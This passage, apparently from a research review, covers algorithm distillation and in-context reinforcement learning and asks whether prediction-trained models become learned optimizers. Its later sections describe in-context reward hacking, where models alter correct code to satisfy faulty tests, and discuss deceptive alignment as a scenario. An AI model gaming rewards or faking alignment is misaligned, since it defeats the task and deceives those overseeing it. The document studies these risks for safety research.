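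Ma and colleagues address the problem with *recurrent algorithm distillation* (RAD), which keeps a summary of older experience. In Dark Room, the model holds up to 25 recent steps in full. When this space is full, a second transformer compresses these steps and the previous summary into 15 vectors, and only the last five steps stay in full. The summary $z$ then changes according to

$$z \leftarrow (1-g)\odot z + g\odot(c+\delta)$$

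where $c$ is the newly compressed version and $\delta$ a learned correction. The gate $g$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for each entry, which sets how much of the old value to replace, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The compressing transformer trains first, along with a helper network that tries to reconstruct the original steps from its summary. It then trains together with the gate and the action-predicting transformer on the loss for predicting actions.

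In the bandit task with an interruption, RAD was trained only on breaks of 50 steps, but it matched UCB even after the breaks of 100 and 200 steps, where AD had performed badly. In Dark Room, RAD earned more reward than AD with about a fifth of the computation per action. In Meta-World, which consists of robot-arm tasks, it generally did as well as AD or better with 7% of the computation. The saving was smaller in Key-to-Door, where RAD needed 42%.

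These results show that a model can keep information long after the original steps have left its window, but they give less evidence about whether it can select what to keep. In the bandit task, the steps during the break have their own observation code, so the model can easily recognise them as irrelevant. The useful information is also compact: a count and an average for each arm, or the coordinates of one or two cells.

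Learning an unfamiliar environment may require much more memory than locating a known kind of goal. In Kirsch's image experiments, the amount of memory available to a network at test time was a better predictor of how well it learned new tasks than its number of weights. A transformer's memory grows roughly with the size of its vectors, the number of layers and the number of tokens in the window. By that measure, the Dark Room AD model of Ma and colleagues has about 61,000 numbers of memory ($64 \times 4 \times 240$), while RAD's summary has 960 ($15 \times 64$). RAD's summary is more than large enough for a pair of coordinates, but might be too small for a more general learning method.

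*State-space models* update a memory of fixed size at every step. In their basic form,

$$h_k = A h_{k-1} + B x_k, \qquad y_k = C h_k$$

where $x_k$ is the input, $h_k$ the memory and $y_k$ the output, and training sets the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. Each new step requires the same amount of computation, however long the history is. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* compares Mamba, a model of this type, with transformers of similar size on four simulated robot tasks. Mamba earned higher returns on all four. The difference was small when an arm had to reach a hidden point or a cheetah had to run at an unknown speed. It was larger when an arm had to push an object to a hidden target or a four-legged robot had to find out which way to run.

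The histories in these experiments were far longer than those in the grid worlds, up to 50,000 steps even after thinning. But the robot still only has to discover a speed, a direction, or one or two positions, and the test tasks use the same robot as the training tasks. The work therefore answers the objection about short windows better than the objection that the models only locate a known kind of goal.

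Neither Mamba nor RAD has been tested on a task where the agent must build up thousands of separate estimates about a random environment. RAD may also be hard to train for such a task. Ma and colleagues call training stability its key limitation, because the learning signal has to pass back through every update of the summary. In Dark Room, they cut the signal off after five updates, or about 100 steps, so the model isn't directly trained to keep information for longer. Kirsch expects that better general-purpose agents will need a much broader range of training tasks and sequence models that can efficiently process hundreds of thousands of steps.

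## What the results show about learned optimization arising from prediction

Gradient descent trains an AD model only to predict actions, yet the model's return rises on new tasks while its weights stay fixed. This result particularly interests people who study AI safety, because a system that only predicts looks like a passive tool. Whether AD undermines that view depends on what counts as optimization.

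### Adaptation, learning rules and search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through network weights for a low loss. A chess program that compares sequences of moves is another. *Mesa-optimization*, or learned optimization, occurs when a training process (the *base optimizer*) produces a model that is itself an optimizer. The *base objective* is the criterion used in training, and the *mesa-objective* is the criterion the model uses in its own search.

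Under this definition, a system's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, the goal an observer would infer from what a system does, which even a bottle cap has in a trivial sense.

A network that "learns" with frozen weights could be doing any of the following:

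| What the network does | Example | Evidence from AD |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts to its history, so that its actions depend on earlier observations and rewards | Returning to the cell where the last reward appeared | Clear |
| Applies a learned learning rule, which improves behaviour on many different tasks | Averaging each arm's payoffs and adding a bonus for uncertainty | Partial |
| Searches internally by comparing candidate actions or plans | Predicting the reward of several routes and taking the best | None so far |

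AD's rising returns demonstrate adaptation directly. The best evidence for a learning rule is that AD performed about as well as UCB on bandits where the usual position of the best arm was reversed, and that Kirsch's related model improved with practice on unfamiliar robots. Detecting internal search would require tracing the network's computations, which nobody appears to have done in an AD model. Fang and Rajan found no planning at decision time in their decision-pretrained networks.

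The categories overlap somewhat. A network that copied UCB exactly would compute a score for every arm and pick the highest, which is a very small search. Copying A3C exactly would require a much more substantial search, by gradient ascent on the weights of a second, simulated network, and a small transformer is unlikely to do that. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge any given model. In 2019 they considered the networks of Duan and colleagues and of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues the closest existing research had come to mesa-optimizers.

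### The argument from prediction

Hubinger and colleagues wrote mainly about models trained by RL, but one of their arguments concerns prediction. Humans often act as optimizers, so a model that predicts humans well may need some machinery for reasoning about optimization. It could then use the same machinery to optimize. In AD, an RL agent takes the place of the human, and the argument becomes:

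1. The training logs contain an agent that gets better at earning reward.
2. A model can predict these logs accurately only if it reproduces the improvement.
3. When the model's predictions serve as actions, the model therefore gets better at earning reward too.

The conclusion is that a system trained without reward can pursue reward when someone puts it to use.

The first premise is true of AD but stronger than necessary. Noise distillation works even though its logs don't come from a learning agent, so the logs only have to show behaviour that improves, whatever the cause.

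The second premise holds only under certain conditions. The context has to be long enough to show the improvement, and there have to be too many tasks to memorise. Hubinger and colleagues have a toy model of why the number of tasks might matter. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits of optimization in total, and building a model that does $x$ bits of optimization for itself at run time uses up $f(x)$ of them. Training spreads the rest over $N$ tasks that each need a different policy, so each task receives

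$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Let $P$ be 1,000 and $f(x)$ be $10x$. With 5 tasks, the total is $200 - x$, and the best choice is a model that does no optimizing of its own. With 100 tasks, the total is $10 + 0.9x$, and the best choice is to put all the effort into a model that optimizes at run time. AD's results on Key-to-Door loosely match this pattern, since AD needed many training tasks to do well on new ones. The match is only loose because memorisation becomes harder with more tasks in any case, and a model that doesn't memorise need not use search instead.

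*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2025) provides some direct evidence that tracking a learner's rewards helps a model predict the learner's actions. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B the logs of simple RL agents learning to cross a 5 × 5 grid, and had it predict each next action. It predicted the same actions better when the logs showed the true rewards than when they showed random ones.

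The third premise doesn't follow from the other two. A model that predicts other agents accurately may still fail when it has to act on its own predictions, as happens with self-delusion in models trained on expert logs. For models trained on learning histories, experiments support the third premise, because the return rose when the model acted in all four of Laskin and colleagues' environments.

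AD models pursue reward in the weak sense that their actions tend to increase it. In a stronger sense, a system pursues reward if it represents reward as its goal and selects actions because they serve that goal. The training process gives little reason to expect this of AD models. In Dark Room, a network that always took the best action given its evidence would return to the goal in the very next episode after finding it. An A3C agent usually wouldn't, because it learns more gradually. The network would therefore assign high probability to actions the agent didn't take throughout the early part of every log, and its loss would be high. Training favours a model that matches the learner's current skill, including its mistakes.

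AD's behaviour falls between pure reward maximization and exact imitation of its source algorithm. It takes longer to become near-optimal when its context starts with worse play, which a pure reward maximizer would have no reason to do. But it also learns faster than its source algorithm, so it doesn't imitate that algorithm exactly. In RL², by contrast, reward is the base objective, so a network that represented reward as its goal would do well in training.

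### Is adaptation surprising?

Some readers of the AD work took it as evidence that a model trained to generate sequences can contain an agent. Others concluded only that a model trained to imitate agents can learn to act like one. They saw no reason in AD to think that a general-purpose text generator, or a model trained as a useful tool, would suddenly develop an agent inside it. The comparison with expert distillation (ED) supports the narrower conclusion. ED's logs also came from agents, but it mostly failed to improve in context, so whatever AD's network contains depends on the data.

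A similar dispute had already arisen over the deep meta-reinforcement learning work of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues. Matt Botvinick, one of the researchers, described how training a network with one learning algorithm had unintentionally produced a second one. This alarmed some people concerned with AI safety, who saw it as a sign that mesa-optimization arises easily.

Critics answered that basic RL theory predicts the result. In a bandit task, an agent can't know which arm is best without keeping track of past rewards, so the best policy must depend on them. RL training tends to find good policies, so one should expect the trained network to use its reward history, just as one expects an agent playing Pong to use the position of the ball. The critics consider it reasonable to call this behavior "learning", but they think it provides practically no evidence that the weights encode a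 search algorithm.

The other side replied that if the result was so obvious, it was strange that experienced researchers had presented it as a discovery. They also found it hard to see how a network could quickly find a target in an unfamiliar maze, as RL² does, without doing something that could be called search. And they pointed out that the researchers had run an experiment designed to distinguish planning from simpler learning, and that its results favoured planning.

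Critics respond that if "search" covers anything that learns quickly, then every generally intelligent system is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment can provide evidence for or against the claim. If "search" means a particular kind of algorithm, they argue, researchers have to look inside the network to detect it. Fang and Rajan's networks illustrate the second point, since their shortcuts looked like planning but seem to have had a simpler cause.

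Some participants proposed a spectrum between a good predictive model and a general learner. A weather model may have learned that rain tends to follow rain. If it must also infer how long rainy spells last at an unfamiliar place from the past few weeks of weather there, its predictions will improve as the record grows. With enough such unknowns, the model starts to resemble a general-purpose learning procedure, even though its only objective is to predict the weather.

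The critics' argument also applies to AD, with the best predictor in place of the best policy, because the best predictor has to reproduce the improvement in the logs. However, training doesn't always find a good solution even when one exists, as the results of RL² on large bandits show. So the AD experiments did establish that gradient descent on a prediction loss finds some form of adaptive behaviour with a small network and a limited set of logs. The critics are right that this is not evidence of internal search. But for many practical purposes, what matters is that behaviour can change substantially after training has ended, however the network does it.

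### Optimizers in plain sequence predictors

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, found a simple form of learned optimization in networks whose training data contained no learner. Developers therefore may not be able to avoid learned optimization just by leaving logs of learners out of the training data.

They trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest kind, each item is a vector $s_t$, and multiplying it by a fixed matrix gives the next one. The network isn't told the matrix, so it has to infer the rule from the sequence so far. One way to do this is to choose a matrix $\Phi$ that makes the error on past items small:

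$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \left\| s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \right\|^2$$

Starting from $\Phi = 0$, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ leads to the prediction

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}\,\langle s_{t'}, s_t\rangle$$

This is linear attention, with each past item as a key, the item after it as the value, and the current item as the query. A single attention layer can therefore fit a model to its context by gradient descent, although the weights do not store the fitted matrix $\Phi$.

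For example, suppose the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4, with each number double the one before. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first step gives $\Phi = 0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1$ and a prediction of 4. Further steps would raise $\Phi$ to 1.5 and then 1.75, giving predictions of 6 and 7, which approach the correct answer of 8.

After training, a network with one layer of linear attention carried out this single step almost exactly. Deeper networks learned a more efficient hybrid, which reduced the error and transformed the data so that each step reduced it more. Von Oswald and colleagues reproduced a trained deep linear network using 16 parameters per attention head instead of 3,200, so the learned computation was highly regular.

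Standard transformers with softmax attention showed signs of the same process. Their first layer joined each item with the one before it, giving the later layers the pairs they needed. A linear decoder applied to those later layers recovered the next item more accurately as the layers got deeper and the context got longer. As context length increased, the prediction error of a seven-layer network fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the proposed algorithm.

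The trained networks could also solve linear regression tasks, although they had never trained on them. When von Oswald and colleagues gave them pairs of inputs and answers, the error fell as the number of examples grew. The networks did worse than they could have because the first layer joined every pair of neighbouring items, including each answer and the unrelated input that followed it.

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) gives a partial theoretical explanation. It proves that a single layer of linear attention learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the first items of the training sequences come from a suitable distribution. Recovering the true rule requires a stronger condition on that distribution, so a network that provably performs gradient descent may still fail to recover the rule.

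These networks are better evidence of an internal optimization process than anything known about AD, because the analysis covers their weights and activations as well as their behaviour. But their internal objective is prediction error on the context, the same kind of quantity that training minimises. The networks don't act, and their data contains nothing that serves as a reward. They show that optimization can arise from prediction without training on learning histories, but they don't show that the pursuit of reward can arise this way.

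### Learning from reward in language models

Language models provide evidence on reward because they train on text rather than on purpose-made learning histories. Besides the grid test, Demircan and colleagues had Llama 3 70B play a game with two choices per episode. The first choice, left or right, led to one of two states, and only the second choice earned points. To do well, the model had to connect the first choice with a later reward. The prompt told it to collect as many points as possible, and the first 7 of the 30 episodes used random choices to make exploration easier.

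The model often found the best policy, while a version with 8 billion parameters performed roughly at chance. Demircan and colleagues compared the model's choices with those of several simple learners. Q-learning, which uses TD errors to learn the long-term value of each action, fit these choices best. A learner that considered only immediate rewards fit somewhat worse, and one that repeated frequent actions fit worse than chance.

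To look for TD errors inside the model, the researchers trained *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that re-express a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features. One feature about halfway through the model had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of the fitted Q-learner. When they set this feature to zero, the model earned less and its choices resembled Q-learning less. Setting an unrelated feature to zero did not make the choices less like Q-learning. In the grid test, disabling four such features clearly reduced the accuracy of the model's predictions, while disabling control features barely reduced it.

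This is stronger evidence for a learned learning rule than any behavioural result, because the intervention shows that the features matter. It is not evidence of search. The correlation is far from perfect. Demircan and colleagues also trained separate autoencoders for each task and did not trace the circuit that produces the signal.

In a third test, the model had to predict the next place in a random walk through a network of named places, with no rewards. Features resembling TD errors appeared again, and disabling the strongest one reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Here the signal tracked which places tend to follow which. The mechanism thus seems useful for prediction in general, which may be why it develops in a model that learns from text.

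*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can use reward on harder problems. After each attempt, a program added the model's answer and a numerical score, labelled as a reward, to the prompt for the next attempt. Some prompts asked for an answer unlike any earlier one, and others asked for the best answer based on those that had scored well. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 produced the answers and, with a different prompt, the scores.

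Within 50 attempts, the model solved 90% of the problems at least once. Taking the best of many independent attempts solved 49%, and having the model criticise and revise its own answers solved 47%. Performance dropped when Song and colleagues replaced all scores with zero or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. In another test, the model wrote abstracts for papers published after its training data ended, with scores based on the true abstracts. Its abstracts kept getting closer to the true ones over 200 attempts, while independent sampling soon stopped improving. The model could not have remembered these abstracts, so it must have used the scores to improve.

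Song and colleagues describe their evidence as a duck test, arguing that the process is probably RL because it looks and behaves like RL. This isn't enough to meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because the same behaviour can come from different internal processes. The result also doesn't isolate prediction as the cause. After learning to predict text, GPT-4.1 had further training, including training to follow instructions. The prompts also asked it to improve, so its higher scores show that it followed an instruction, not that it adopted reward as a goal unprompted.

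Language models mostly explored poorly in bandit experiments. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose among five buttons, one of which gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button in more than 60% of 500-round runs, much like a greedy player. Only one of the combinations of model and prompt they tried explored well. It used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a summary of how often it had pressed each button and the average reward from each. The same setup without the summary failed to explore well.

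These models are now old, and later ones do better, though not uniformly. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that reasoning models outperformed others, and that language models used evidence well on small problems but got worse on moderately large ones. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the meaning of the options biases exploration, so a model may favour an option because of its name rather than its past results.

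Performance also depends heavily on how the history enters the prompt. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), a Llama model had to sort bank customers' questions into categories with arbitrary labels, and received only a reward as feedback. Its accuracy stayed at 2% with the simplest method, but rose from 3% to 58% with a method that added randomness. The upper bound was 78%.

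Learning histories are therefore not necessary for a model to use reward in its context, but they seem to supply exploration, which language models have had trouble with. Demircan and colleagues began with random choices, and Song and colleagues' prompts often asked for something new, whereas an AD model learns to explore from the logs. Experiments with language models also can't cleanly test whether such logs are needed, because text from the internet contains many records of people who try something, report what went wrong and do better next time, as well as descriptions of RL algorithms.

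### Why frozen weights are not enough for safety

Even after thorough testing, a predictor with frozen weights can start to behave differently. AD's behaviour changes from one episode to the next, so a test that lasted one episode would miss most of what the model can do. Hubinger and colleagues mention that a model may run for longer, or have access to more memories, in use than in training. Tests of a model that learns in context should therefore run for as long as the model will in practice. Clearing the context removes whatever the model has learned there, a safeguard that in-weights learning lacks.

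A model may also learn undesirable behavior from feedback, such as *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in a reward signal instead of doing the intended task. Reward hacking usually develops during training, but *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that a model with fixed parameters can do it by adapting to feedback in its context. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) found that in-context reinforcement learning can make otherwise honest models hack their reward.

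*COBALT* (2026) studied in-context reward hacking in programming by giving language models faulty test cases that made correct programs appear to fail. The right response is to keep the program and reject the test. Even the latest models showed considerable reward hacking, and training on examples with faulty tests only partly reduced it. The pressure to change a correct program comes from repetition, because the model must reject the same false feedback each time it returns.

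For AD, the source algorithm determines what the model learns to pursue. If the source agents had learned to exploit a flaw in their reward, their histories would record that learning, and a model trained on them would probably learn to look for similar flaws in new tasks. Screening only the final behaviour in the logs might miss the search for the flaw, because it happens earlier.

Developers who want a fixed imitator can make in-context improvement less likely by leaving early failures and rewards out of the training data, as was done for Gato, or by keeping the context window short. But a model that can't learn from its mistakes is less useful. These measures also do little to prevent such improvement in large language models, which can learn from reward without a dedicated set of learning histories.

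The AD results do not bear on *deceptive alignment*, the most serious possibility that Hubinger and colleagues discuss. In this scenario, a mesa-optimizer has a model of what its training rewards and acts accordingly, but only as a means to some other objective. AD models are small networks that control agents in grids and simple simulations, and there is no sign that they represent their own training process.

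### Distilling algorithms that respect a safety limit

A model that acquires its source algorithm's way of learning might also avoid risks as that algorithm does. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on tasks in which each step has a cost as well as a reward. A robot might incur a cost for touching a hazard or exceeding a speed limit. The model must earn a high return while keeping the expected cost of every episode within a given limit, including early episodes when it is still exploring.

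In earlier work, *safe AD* learned from the histories of a safe RL algorithm and performed poorly. Its return stayed below zero on two simulated walking robots with hidden speed limits, and it rarely reached the goal in a driving task. Kwon and colleagues suspected that the data was the problem, because the source algorithm had a single fixed cost limit. Its histories showed improvement, but not how to search for an unknown goal at low cost or how to act when little of the budget remains.

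They replaced the source with a purpose-built teacher. It searches until it encounters a first reward (or, in the speed tasks, a first cost), and searches more widely if more budget is left. It then switches to an expert policy that makes the best use of what it has found within the remaining budget. The teacher never sees the hidden goal, hazards or speed limit. It acts only on information the student also receives, which avoids the problem with expert logs.

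Kwon and colleagues also varied the budget between histories. In a Dark Room with hidden obstacles, varying the budget raised safe AD's return and lowered its cost compared with a fixed budget. In the other environments it also raised the return, but the cost rose in some and fell in others.

Their second change acts on the model's output. An added part of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(a)$ of each action, and the program adjusts the action probabilities to

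$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi_\theta(a)\, e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the distilled policy. If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 1 and 0, then $\lambda = 1$ reduces the probability of the costly one from 50% to 27%, and $\lambda = 2$ reduces it to 12%. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero. It goes up after an episode that exceeds the budget and down after one that stays below it. The weights stay fixed, so the system now adapts both through its context and through this explicit rule.

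The adjusted model had a lower average cost than safe AD in all five environments, but a lower final return in four. On the four-legged Ant robot, the share of episodes over budget fell from 36% to 18%, and the return fell by about 18%. But the episodes over budget exceeded it by about twice as much, so the average excess did not change. On the HalfCheetah robot, the adjusted model went over budget in 16% of episodes, compared with 12% for safe AD, though by less each time.

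The method therefore reduces risk but doesn't guarantee that the model stays within its budget. The cost predictor covers only the next step, so it can't identify an action that seems harmless but leads to higher costs later. The multiplier changes only after an episode ends, which is too late if a single violation is serious. It also doesn't account for all of the improvement. On Ant, the adjusted model already had a lower cost than safe AD when its multiplier was held at zero, and turning the multiplier on raised the average cost.

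### How to separate seeking reward from imitating improvement

On ordinary learning histories, an agent that seeks reward and a model that imitates improvement behave much alike, because the algorithm that produced the histories gets better at earning reward. They can be distinguished only when continuing the history and earning more reward require different actions.

One such experiment would train a model on learners that improve and then get worse. An RL agent learns from scratch to find the goal in Dark Room. Halfway through, the researchers reverse the sign of the reward in the agent's updates, so it gradually learns to avoid the goal. The log still shows the original reward. The researchers then train a transformer on many such histories in the usual way and test it on new goals. Its return should rise and later fall if it imitates the RL agent, but rise and stay high if it has learned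 to maximize the reward in its input.

Under the theory of the ideal predictor, the first outcome is more likely, because a model that stayed at the goal would predict the second half of every log badly. That outcome would confirm that the data determine the direction in which an AD model changes. It would not show what a model trained on ordinary, improving histories is doing, because the two models would have different weights.

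Researchers could test an ordinary AD model by changing the order of the episodes in its context. They could take four episodes from a held-out task, with 2, 6, 10 and 14 rewarded steps, and fill the context with them in either rising or falling order. Both contexts would contain the same rewards in the same cell, and so the same information about the goal.

| Tendency of the model | Next episode after rising order | Next episode after falling order |
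|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward | Close to the maximum | Close to the maximum |
| Continues the trend | Better than 14 | Worse than 2 |
| Matches the latest play | About 14 | About 2 |

Falling sequences are rare in ordinary learning histories, so a poor result could mean only that the context was unfamiliar to the model. Including some worsening learners in the training data would make the comparison fairer. A model that only looks up the last reward would also do well in both conditions, so a good result in Dark Room would need a follow-up on a task that simple lookup can't solve.

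The most informative result would come from a model trained on both improving and declining learners. In training, the model would have achieved a lower loss by predicting a declining learner's worsening actions. If it went back to the goal anyway when given a declining history, it would be giving up accuracy to gain reward. That would be much better evidence that it has an objective of its own than any rising return so far.
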